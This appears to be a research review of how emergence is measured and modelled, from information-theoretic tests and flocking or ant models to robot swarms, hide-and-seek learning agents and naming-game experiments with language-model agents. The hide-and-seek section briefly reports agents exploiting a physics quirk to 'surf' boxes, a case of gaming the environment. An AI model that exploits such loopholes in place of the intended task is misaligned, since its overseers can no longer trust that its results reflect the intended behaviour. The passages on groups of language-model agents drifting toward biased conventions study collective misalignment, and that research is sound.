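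Parity predicts itself here although no bit predicts any other, which Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling. They use "downward causation" for cases where a property of the whole predicts the future of one part, as it would if the parity of all the bits determined the next value of the first bit. Defenders of strong emergence use the same phrase for new causal powers, but this example involves none, because an ordinary rule that takes all the bits as input produces the effect.

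A less artificial example uses the Game of Life. Rosas and colleagues placed two "particles", patterns of live cells that hold together, facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. They defined V as the types of particle present. The starting types carried 0.99 units of information about the final types, and Ψ was 0.58, so the separate contributions of all 225 cells summed to only about 0.41.

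The result agrees with the usual view that the Game of Life is emergent, but Ψ does not measure what Bedau meant by weak emergence. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is about predictive power and does not satisfy conventional definitions of weak emergence. Conserved parity shows the difference. Anyone who knows the parity now knows it a million steps later, so there is a short cut to predicting it, and Bedau would not call the parity weakly emergent.

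### Agreement that fails and independence that passes

If a system consists of ten identical copies of one random bit that never changes, and V is their common value, then V perfectly predicts its own future value, which gives 1 bit of information. Each copy gives the same bit, and the sum counts it ten times, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

A group in perfect agreement can therefore fail this test badly. Yet physicists treat it as a standard case of emergence when the atoms of a magnet align without an outside field. A group of AI agents that had settled on one of two conventions would look much like the ten copies. If the agents' training always led them to the same convention, V would never vary and Ψ would be 0, which is higher than −9 even though that group has done less to produce its agreement. So a low Ψ in a group that agrees is not evidence against emergence.

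Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, try to correct the double-counting. Their first correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n components share about the whole's future. They tested it on a simulation of ten birds that steer towards the flock, line up with their neighbours and avoid collisions, with the flock's centre as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation. Ψ then averaged −1.39 over 20 runs (standard deviation 1.65), so some runs may well have been positive. The correction raised the average to 0.66 (standard deviation 0.21). In films of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, it raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98.

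The correction raises the ten copies' score from −9 to −9 + 9 × 1 = 0. This removes the penalty for agreement but does not indicate emergence, since nothing about the common value requires more than one copy. The rigid flock scores above zero because its birds are similar but not identical. With every order of correction included, it scores higher than a looser flock that forms and breaks up, reversing the ranking by uncorrected Ψ. Sas and colleagues want a finer exploration of the simulation before anyone draws a firm conclusion from this reversal.

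Ψ can also be positive when the components do not affect one another. Suppose ten coins are tossed and left on a table, and V is the parity of the number of heads. The current parity perfectly predicts the later parity, and no single coin helps to predict it. Over many repetitions Ψ = 1, the same score as for the ten bits whose rule conserves parity. Yet someone could predict what all ten coins will do by testing each one alone and finding that it stays as it fell.

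Emergence capacity has the same fault under the minimum rule. Two coins that each keep the side they landed on score 1 bit of synergy when the target is their joint future (last row of the table above). Liardi and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two series depend strongly on their own pasts and hardly at all on each other, and say that one would expect mostly unique information there. This matters for AI because agents that keep notes tend to repeat themselves, so a group of them could pass the test even while ignoring one another.

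Riedl and Rosas warn that when Ψ is positive and the parts' contributions vanish, the score reflects the macroscopic variable rather than synergy. This warning applies to both the coins and conserved parity, but a comparison with altered data can distinguish them. The comparison replaces one component's record with its record from a different run. The coins still score 1, because the substitute coin also stays as it fell. The score for conserved parity drops to 0, because the substitute bit no longer combines with the other nine to conserve parity. Riedl used a comparison of this kind when applying emergence capacity and Ψ to groups of language-model agents in a guessing game, shifting the agents' records in time so that each kept its own pattern but lost its alignment with the others. Without such a comparison, a score gives little evidence about whether agents affect one another.

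### Two rival measures

Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a different measure of causal emergence in 2013. They compare how strongly a system's present state determines its future state in a detailed description and in a coarse-grained one, and call the system emergent if the present determines the future more strongly in the coarse-grained description. Ordinary mutual information can't be higher in the coarse-grained description, because discarding detail cannot add information. Hoel's measure, effective information, can be higher because it treats all the possible present states of each description as equally likely.

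A machine with four states shows how this works. From A, B or C it moves at random to one of those three, and from D it stays at D. If all four states are equally likely, the present state carries 0.811 bits of information about the next. Merging A, B and C into a single state gives a machine with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If those two are equally likely, the present state carries 1 bit, so the coarse-grained description scores higher. But the entire gain comes from the change in weights, since A, B and C together have a weight of three quarters in the first calculation and one half in the second.

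Rosas and colleagues, who offer a competing theory, object that the method may count transitions that the system never makes. They also object that researchers must know the detailed transition probabilities exactly, which they rarely can. But the method sets a system to each of its states in turn, as an experimenter would to test causes, and the result does not depend on which states the system happened to visit. The second objection is probably decisive for language-model agents, because each agent's state includes all the text it has in view, and there are too many possible texts to list or try.

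Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macroscopic variable dynamically independent if, given the variable's own history, the history of the parts does not improve predictions of the variable's future, or I(V_{t+1}; X_past | V_past) = 0. This fits the physicists' idea of emergence better than Ψ does, because it tests whether the large-scale description is self-contained. It also does not penalize agreement among the parts. But it does not require the parts to interact, so the parity of the coins on the table passes the test.

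| System and macroscopic variable | Ψ | Ψ after first correction | Effective information, coarse and detailed | Dynamically independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bits redrawn at each step with parity conserved; parity | 1 | 1 | 1 bit and 1 bit | Yes |
| Ten copies of one persisting bit; common value | −9 | 0 | Unknown | Yes |
| Ten coins that stay as they fell; parity | 1 | 1 | 1 bit and 10 bits | Yes |

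The effective information of the ten copies is unknown because the record contains only two of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten bits. The record does not show what the copies would do if they disagreed.

### Choices that affect the result

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory leaves researchers to choose the parts, the target, the timescale and the redundancy measure, and that these choices limit any claim. The choice of parts alone can create or remove synergy. In the exclusive-or example, a researcher can describe the same system using the first bit and a variable that records whether the two bits differ. That variable carries all the information about the target, so the synergy disappears. Mediano and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers when the parts change. That is reasonable when the parts are obvious,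 as with birds, but a researcher studying AI agents could count an agent and its stored notes as one component or two, and might get different results.

Timescale also matters. Rosas and colleagues analysed signals from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain and defined V as the animal's wrist position as predicted from those signals. V met their criterion at delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. At longer delays, V and the individual electrodes were about equally poor predictors. A group of agents that exchange messages every minute might also pass at one delay and fail at another.

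The choice of redundancy measure is harder to settle. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. For AND, the minimum rule gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a measure that defines synergy as the most information one can reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. Revealing whether the two input bits differ meets this condition and provides 0.311 bits about the output, so AND has 0.311 bits of synergy under this definition. Sas and colleagues say that different measures tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice, which offers some reassurance about whether synergy is present but less about how much there is.

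Some of the properties that people want from a redundancy measure conflict, so better mathematics will not remove all of this disagreement. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that any measure satisfying both Williams and Beer's basic axioms and the identity axiom must sometimes produce negative parts. The identity axiom requires that when the target is a list of two sources, their redundancy equals their mutual information, which is zero if they are independent.

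The conflict appears with three bits, where two are independent and fair and the third is their exclusive-or. The target consists of all three bits but contains only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third. Any two are also independent, so under the identity axiom they have no redundant information about the target. Yet each bit can be learned either directly or from the other two, which gives three separate 1-bit redundancies, each between one source and the remaining pair. These add up to 3 bits, more than the target contains, so some other part of the decomposition has to be negative. The axioms therefore can't all hold, and researchers disagree about which to give up.

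The full decomposition also quickly becomes unmanageable as sources are added. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579. Six give more than 7.8 million, and Riedl and Rosas treat six as the point where the calculation becomes intractable. For larger groups, researchers examine pairs or triplets, calculate only selected parts, or use a summary such as the O-information, which measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

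A lack of data is another problem. A group of ten agents, each with only two possible states, has 1,024 joint states, and a few hundred rounds of play cannot show how often each one occurs. Riedl and Rosas note that simple estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high and inflate estimates of synergy. Language-model agents produce text, so a researcher has to reduce each message to one of a few categories before calculating anything. That step may discard the information the agents were using to coordinate.

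Even an accurate score measures prediction, not necessarily causation. Mediano and colleagues explain that the results support a causal interpretation if they come from deliberate interventions and the system meets some further conditions. If the data come from passive observation, an unmeasured influence on several agents may be responsible for the score. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend randomly varying a feature of the system, such as the agents' instructions, and measuring whether synergy changes with it.

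### Whether simpler measures would do

Despite these difficulties, Riedl and Rosas see the decomposition as useful, mainly as a guide to what simpler tests capture. They do not want to replace established measures, but they argue that simpler ones, such as plain mutual information, mix up different things, so researchers who use them need further tests to rule out other explanations. The table of small systems supports this argument, since exclusive-or and the copied bit both have 1 bit of total information, although exclusive-or needs both sources and the copied bit needs only one.

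They accept that O-information and similar summaries are useful and easier to compute, but argue that these cannot replace the distinction between synergy and redundancy, which is needed to say precisely what a claim of emergence means. They also argue that methods for studying interactions among three or more components describe the structure of an interaction but not which type of information it provides about a target.

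These replies justify the vocabulary better than the calculations. Ψ, the measure researchers can compute for large groups, is itself a simple subtraction that mixes synergy with redundancy. When researchers compute synergy and redundancy separately, the results depend on which of at least 19 approaches they use.

Riedl and Rosas also use the decomposition, without computing it, to argue that people and an AI produce synergy when they answer questions together. People improved with the AI's help even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so the gain was not simply the AI's own knowledge. On hard questions, people working alone rarely had the answer either, so redundancy can explain little of the gain. The AI may only have helped people recall something they already knew, but Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy too, because the knowledge did not appear in the person's answers without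 the AI. This follows from their definition, but it makes the definition very broad, since a hint that jogs someone's memory would also produce synergy.

Their practical advice is easier to accept. They ask researchers to report which parts, target, delay and redundancy measure they chose, to try at least one alternative for each, and to compare the result with suitably shuffled data. They also recommend testing the software on systems with known answers, including a copied bit, exclusive-or and AND, before trusting its results for a group of agents.

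## Models and robots that follow simple rules

A simulation starts from rules that a researcher writes for the components, whereas the formal tests start from a record of what components did. If a pattern appears in the simulated system as a whole, those rules are sufficient to produce it.

### Flocks

To show a flock of birds, a computer animator in the 1980s could script a path for every bird, which was tedious and hard to edit. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, which programmers now usually call separation, alignment and cohesion:

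- Separation: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
- Alignment: match the speed and direction of nearby flockmates.
- Cohesion: stay close to nearby flockmates by steering towards their centre.

Each rule produces an acceleration, and the program has to combine them. Averaging usually works, but if one rule would turn the boid left and another would turn it right, the accelerations cancel and the boid may fly straight into a wall. Reynolds therefore gave each boid a fixed maximum acceleration and allotted it to the rules in order of priority, with separation first. In an emergency, a boid can use all its acceleration to avoid a collision and briefly ignore the flock.

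The simulation looked more like a flock when each boid had less information about the flock as a whole and responded mainly to nearby flockmates. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and the members of a scattered flock all converged on that point at once. In the later version, a flockmate's influence falls with the square of its distance. A boid deep inside the flock has neighbours on every side and is pulled only weakly, while one at the edge has neighbours on one side only and turns inwards. Because each boid only has to stay with its neighbours, small flocks merge when they meet, and a large one can split around an obstacle.

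Reynolds also used some central control. To make a flock enter a scene on time, he added a "migratory urge", a target that the animator's script sent to every boid. The script set the flock's route, while the boids' interactions determined its shape and how it split and merged.

The evidence that real birds behave this way was thin. Reynolds wrote that the validity of his simulations was hard to measure objectively, and he relied partly on viewers recognising a flock at once. He also reported that a turn can spread through a real flock three times as fast as the birds' reaction times would suggest, perhaps because birds see the turn coming from a distance and time their own to match it. His rules do not explain this. He thought his model suited herds and schools of fish better, since their members cannot see far.

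### Trails and other marks left in the environment

Boids respond directly to one another, but components can also coordinate through changes they make to their surroundings. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this stigmergy in 1959. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that he was trying to resolve a paradox, which is that each insect in a colony seems to work alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Grassé studied termites repairing a nest. A partly built structure prompts a worker to add to it. The addition changes the structure, which may prompt a different action from the same worker or another one, so the workers do not need to exchange messages about the job.

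A solitary wasp lines a hole with mud and builds a funnel above it in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp had completed the third stage. The damage resembled the hole on which a wasp normally starts to build, and after inspecting it several times, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. AI agents that coordinate through shared files could have the same weakness, because one misleading file might prompt every agent that reads it to take the wrong action.

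Ants coordinate in this way when they lay trails of pheromone, a chemical that other ants follow. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* (Sumpter, Mann and Perna, 2012) describes a standard experiment in which ants leave their nest by a bridge with two branches, each leading to a different food source. When few ants are moving, they choose branches at random. As the flow increases, a trail forms to only one source, and when that source gets crowded, a second trail forms.

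Models of this experiment produce a single trail only if the ants' response is nonlinear, meaning that they favour the stronger scent disproportionately. If the left branch has 60% of the pheromone and 60% of ants choose it, its lead does not grow on average. If ants instead choose in proportion to the square of the concentration, the share going left is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. Those ants lay more pheromone there, and the lead grows until nearly all the traffic uses one branch. This is the positive feedback that De Wolf and Holvoet describe.

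### Majority-following and its threshold

The same kind of feedback operates when agents copy the more popular of two options. The Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, shows exactly when copying will produce agreement. Each atom in the model has a "spin" that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours, while heat disturbs the alignment. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, point out that it can also serve as a very simple model of opinion, in which agents follow the majority of those they interact with. The Curie-Weiss model is the version in which everyone interacts with everyone else, which is less realistic but can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

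Suppose many agents each hold option A or option B. Let m be the average of their choices, with A counted as +1 and B as −1, so m = 0 if the group is evenly split and m = 1 if everyone holds A. In each round every agent chooses again, and the odds of A against B are exp(2βm) to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the more popular option. If β = 0, the agents ignore one another and choose A or B with equal probability. In a magnet, β is high when the temperature is low.

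Those odds give each agent the following probability of choosing A:

P(A) = exp(βm) / [exp(βm) + exp(−βm)] = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. An agent's average choice is P(A) − P(B) = tanh(βm), so in a very large group this is also the value of m in the next round. The group stops changing when

m = tanh(βm).

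An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. Whether any other value does depends on β. For any x other than zero, tanh(x) is closer to zero than x is. So if β is 1 or less, tanh(βm) is closer to zero than any nonzero m, which means that every lead shrinks and only the even split satisfies the equation. For example, if β = 0.8 and 55% of a group hold A, m starts at 0.1, falls to 0.080, 0.064 and 0.051 over the next three rounds, and continues towards zero.

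With β = 1.5, the same starting lead grows. The average m goes from 0.1 to 0.149, 0.220 and 0.318, and settles near 0.86, when about 93% of the group hold A. If B starts with the lead, m settles near −0.86. The threshold is at β = 1 because each round multiplies a small lead by roughly β. Above the threshold, the even split still solves the equation but is unstable.

| Majority force β | Chance that an agent chooses A when 55% of the group hold it | Final share holding the more popular option |
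|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 55.5% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 57.4% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 59.9% | 98% |

The second column changes gradually, while the third stays at 50% up to the threshold and then rises steeply. This is a phase transition, and β is its control parameter, as density was for the cars on the circular track. If single agents with β = 0.8 and β = 1.5 were told that 55% of a group preferred A, their responses would differ by only three or four percentage points. But a group of agents with β = 0.8 ends evenly divided, while a group with β = 1.5 comes close to unanimity.

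The model is also a clear example of symmetry breaking. Above the threshold, a group that starts evenly split ends up mostly on one side, and which side is random.

These results are exact only for an infinitely large group. In a group of 100 agents with β = 0.8, the share choosing A typically varies by about 8 percentage points either side of 50%, compared with 5 points for 100 independent coin tosses. Above the threshold, a small group can also switch from one option to the other after a run of unlikely choices, though the wait becomes extremely long as the group grows. An experimenter with a few dozen agents would therefore see a gradual change around the threshold rather than a sharp one.

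Bedau would probably not call the final share weakly emergent in his strict sense, because the equation predicts it without a simulation. This is useful for AI research because an experimenter who can measure β on single agents, as some have since done with language models, can use the equation to predict how a well-mixed group of them should behave. If the group behaved differently, its agents would be responding to more than the size of the majority.

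Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that people are nothing like the simple particles of physics, and that it is hardly realistic to assume everyone in a society interacts with everyone else. They defend such models by appealing to universality, the finding that many large-scale patterns depend on a few general features, such as symmetry, and hardly at all on the details of the components. But they concede that physicists had "mainly justified" their many social models by "vague plausibility arguments" and had done very little to test them against data.

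### The same pattern from different rules

Universality also makes it hard to infer the rules that individual members follow from the group's pattern, because many different rules can produce the same pattern. Researchers who study animals have repeatedly run into this problem.

In a model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and co-workers, each particle turns towards the average direction of the particles near it. As the number of particles increases, disordered movement gives way to collective motion in one direction. Experimenters found the same transition in locusts, first marching around a ring and later in the field. Sumpter and colleagues report that other researchers altered what the locusts could see and feel, and found that stimuli from behind produced the collective march. Hungry locusts eat one another, so the insects may be chasing those in front and fleeing those behind. The model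 correctly predicted the group's transition, although the locusts may not be trying to align with one another.

Sumpter and colleagues tried to determine which rules glass prawns follow as they move around a ring 20 cm across. Several models reproduced the change from disordered to aligned motion, so they calculated how probable each model made the actual turns of individual prawns. In the best-scoring model, prawns responded to others much farther away than they could plausibly sense. Among the models that did well, only those that gave the prawns a memory of earlier encounters had a realistic range, and the group pattern alone would not have shown that memory mattered.

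In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) directly measured the rule that individual ants follow. They filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone concentration at each point. The local concentration affected how the ants turned but hardly affected their speed. Once there is enough pheromone to detect, the angle of the turn is proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), where L and R are the concentrations to the left and right. This response is essentially linear, whereas the models of the two-branched bridge need a nonlinear one. Sumpter and colleagues explain the difference by showing that many small turns along a trail add up to a nonlinear choice between branches.

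Even then, simulated ants that followed the measured rule did not quite match real ones. They formed more closed loops, which reinforced themselves and never disappeared. Real ants may also keep track of their position or respond to each other directly. The form of the movement rule matters too. In *Walk this way*, a study of ants foraging among several food sources, simulated ants step towards stronger pheromone. *Walk this way* acknowledges that models in which ants turn towards stronger pheromone give more robust and realistic results. It adds that an ant that turns can follow a trail with a clear ridge of scent even if the scent gets no stronger along the trail.

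A simulation that produces a pattern without a leader or a plan shows that the pattern does not need either. To identify the rule that a real system follows, researchers must measure its individual members and then check that the measured rule reproduces the group's behavior.

### A thousand robots

Physical components, unlike simulated ones, do not follow their rules exactly. In 2014, Michael Rubenstein and two colleagues at Harvard University tested whether 1,024 small robots called Kilobots could arrange themselves into a given shape by following local rules. Each robot slides on vibrating motors and exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 cm away, about three times its own width. It can estimate a neighbour's distance but not its direction.

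The experimenters supplied some things centrally. Every robot had the same program, which included a picture of the target shape and its size. A user also placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the group to fix where the shape would form and which way it would face. The robots did the rest through local interactions:

1. A seed sends out a number, and robots pass it on, adding one each time. Each robot thus learns roughly how many steps it is from the seed.
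2. By comparing numbers with its neighbours, a robot can tell whether it is on the outer edge and free to move. Chance determines which of these robots set off, so that they do not all move at once.
3. A moving robot follows the edge of the group until it reaches the seeds. There it calculates its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already know theirs.
4. It compares its coordinates with the picture. Once inside the shape, it keeps moving until it is about to leave again or is next to a stationary robot with the same number. Then it stops for good and becomes a reference point for later arrivals.

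The full group formed two different shapes in this way, each in about 12 hours. The researchers ran 11 more trials with fewer robots, and all the trials succeeded without human help, although some shapes came out warped. In ten of the smaller trials, about 100 robots formed the same rectangle with similar accuracy, but they packed together differently each time.

With a thousand robots running for hours, rare faults such as a failed motor were inevitable, and one stuck robot could block all the robots behind it. The robots therefore needed local rules for repair as well as for building. A robot could not sense such a fault directly, but it could infer one from its measured distances to its neighbours, then restart its motors or signal to others to go around it.

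The finished shapes were not emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because every robot carried a picture of the result. Two patterns that nobody had programmed are better candidates for emergence. Queues formed behind slow robots, like the jam on the circular track. Moving robots also knocked into stationary ones and left sharp corners in the waiting group, which caused more collisions. Idealised models of robot swarms do not predict either effect. Rubenstein and his colleagues had written the whole program but still had to run the physical robots to discover these patterns.

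Rubenstein hoped that later robots would work out what shape a situation calls for. In National Geographic's *a swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, he gave the example of fire ants, which can form a bridge when they reach water without being shown a picture of one. He said nobody really understood how to make robots do this.

### Hide-and-seek between agents that learn

Boids and Kilobots follow rules that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, a training program instead rewards an agent for results and adjusts its neural network so that the agent repeats what earned the reward. When several agents train together, each one's best behaviour depends on what the others have learned. An experiment by OpenAI became a well-known example of this co-adaptation.

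In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place. Hiders earned +1 at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. For a period at the start, only the hiders could move. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

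At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began moving boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building a shelter. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

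Each strategy made sense only as a response to the one before it. Hiding ramps, for example, is pointless if opponents never use them. The rewards and rules stayed the same throughout, but the problem each team posed for the other changed, as with Holland's foxes and hares.

The sequence also depended on conditions the experimenters chose. Only four stages appeared when they removed the walls, and only two when they also reduced each side to one agent. One-against-one games with random walls and rooms still produced all six stages, so competition between teams mattered more than teamwork within them. Agents could surf only because a quirk in the simulation let them propel themselves while standing on a box they were holding.

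Training was also more centralised than play. Each agent acted on what it could observe, but during training the part of the program that estimated how well an agent was doing had information about the entire environment. When Baker and colleagues restricted that information too, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got beyond using ramps. The agents normally shared one set of network parameters, although agents with separate parameters also reached all six stages with more training.

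Larger teams divided the work to some extent. During the preparation period, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are modest for two or three times as many agents, though the number of available boxes limits how large they could be.

In a variant of the game, hiders had to keep seekers away from food, and the experimenters expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation period, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. The experimenters had written the reward but not the strategy, and they could not work out the strategy from the network's 1.6 million parameters. To track the agents' behavior in the main experiment, they measured how far boxes and ramps moved and counted how many the agents locked. The distance a box moved,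 however, did not show where an agent had taken it.

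## Experiments on shared conventions among language-model agents

Nobody writes the rules for how a language-model agent responds to other agents, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. One such experiment is the naming game, in which a group may settle on one of several equally good names without being asked to agree. Simulations of the game date from the 1990s, and in 2015 Centola and Baronchelli found that human volunteers who play it also reach agreement.

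In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model, and used ten letters of the alphabet as the names.

1. The program draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and a record of its last five rounds. The record lists its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it won or lost.
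3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The round enters each agent's memory and pushes out the oldest one once the memory is full.

Each agent reads instructions for a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, then answers which letter Player 1 should pick. The instructions don't mention a population or a change of partner, and no agent earns anything for agreement across the group.

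Agents still reached agreement with all four models tested: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first several letters were about equally common, and then one took over. This took about 15 population rounds, except with Llama 2, the least advanced model, which took longer. If a population round is as many pairings as there are agents, as later work by the same research group defines it, each agent played about 30 times in those 15 rounds. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in a similar number of population rounds, and so did groups that chose among all 26 letters.

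### How neutral agents produce a biased group

If the letters were interchangeable, each should win equally often, as symmetry breaking requires, but some won more often than others. In some cases, this was because individual agents already favored one letter. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, and the groups settled on A.

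Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the agents only Q and M, and tested each model's first choice thousands of times. No model showed a statistically detectable preference, and single Llama 3 agents picked M slightly less than half the time. Yet in 40 runs per model, groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M every time, and groups of Llama 2 agents did so 36 times. Claude groups chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. This is weaker evidence of a group preference, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

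The bias comes from how agents respond to what they remember. The table rearranges the Llama 3.1 measurements so that each row compares two mirror-image histories. An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same number in both columns.

| What the agent remembers | Chance of copying the last partner if that partner chose M | Chance of copying the last partner if that partner chose Q |
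|---|---|---|
| One match | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| One mismatch | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches, having switched letters in between | 84.8% | 45.1% |

Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just matched, and usually switch to their partner's letter after a mismatch. If every agent always copied its last partner, a match would change nothing and a mismatch would only swap the two agents' letters, so a group that began with 12 agents on each letter would stay at 12 and 12. Agreement therefore has to come from exceptions to this habit. The largest exception is in the last row, where M spreads because agents that have just seen M usually adopt it, while agents that have just seen Q keep M more often than not.

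After a single round, 51.3% of Llama 3.1 agents chose Q, and an experimenter who stopped there would have wrongly predicted that Q would become the shared convention.

Flint Ashery and colleagues say that collective bias can arise among individually unbiased agents. Single agents are unbiased in their first choice, but the table shows that they are biased once they have a history. An experimenter could find this bias without assembling a group, by presenting one agent with invented histories.

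In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. A remembered round can take four forms, so a memory of up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups without calling the model again, and the simulations closely matched groups of real agents. The group's behaviour therefore follows from measurements on single agents, but one has to run the simulation or solve a large set of equations to find out what it is, which makes it weakly emergent in Bedau's practical sense.

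The follow-up tested GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 agents on pairs of words that might reveal social bias. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' first preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents converged on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", although the four models' first choices were nearly identical.

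Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. A few early matches can decide which word a small group adopts, but their effect averages out as the group grows. Above a certain size, the same word wins every run in which the group agrees. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on ten agents could therefore show only a mild tendency toward a word that a thousand copies of the same model would adopt every time they agreed.

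### How many dissenters overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable an established convention is. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other. The group abandons its convention when the share of committed agents reaches a critical mass. Below that share, the group stays in a mixed state because the committed agents never switch letters.

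| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In experiments with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found a threshold of about 25%. Claude comes close to that, since each agent in a group of 24 accounts for about four percentage points, but the other models do not. Llama 2 needed a majority of committed agents to overturn M, and Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q drifted to M with no committed agents at all. This may be because, as the table of memory states shows, an agent still plays M 1.1% of the time after two matches on Q, but plays Q only 0.1% of the time after two matches on M.

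The exact percentages are tentative. For three of the models, a change counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 groups were also larger, their agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and the result comes from three runs.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar spread among smaller models, using minorities of between 10% and 40%. Groups switched to the minority's convention at 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. Groups of Gemma 2 and Mistral agents did not switch in most runs at any share tested. Groups of many language models, like groups of people, seem to have a tipping point, but there is little reason to expect it to be the 25% found in people.

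### The objection from training data

Agents in the naming game may also already know the group pattern from their training. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the agents might be reproducing published results, and that nobody could tell this apart from spontaneous agreement by watching them play.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final outcome correctly. The last question was rather leading, because it assumed the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the names would help, because a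 model could still recognise the structure. They thought a completely new game might help, but that it would be hard to invent one that would also help researchers understand human behaviour.

They also objected that the simulation's code discards an agent's other names after a match, which makes later matches on the same name trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. The follow-up study is a better answer, because nearly all groups still agree even though its simulated agents have only a memory of recent rounds and nothing removes a word from their options.

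On training data, the reply makes several arguments:

- Asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, all eight models tested said one opponent, in every one of five attempts. They do not seem to recognise the naming game, which researchers normally study in populations.
- If each agent locked in its first successful name, as the models recommend, different pairs would hold to different names and the group would never agree.
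- Agents that were acting out a script would keep an established convention, but committed minorities overturned it, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any prompting.
- The direction and strength of collective bias differ from model to model, and known results about coordination games do not say which letter should win.

The third argument is weaker than the second. A minority's success shows that the agents had not memorised the outcome, but they could still have memorised a strategy, because an agent that had learned from textbooks to match its partner would also change its choice after repeated mismatches. The example of agents that only ever swap letters supports the second argument, because the group stays divided even when its members follow a flexible version of the textbook advice.

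Barrie and Törnberg show that training can supply much of an agent's strategy, and that agreement among agents is not enough to rule this out. Flint Ashery and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the interactions, which is compatible with the first finding. Each agent has access only to its own last five rounds, so even an agent that predicted the group would converge could not determine which letter the others were converging on.

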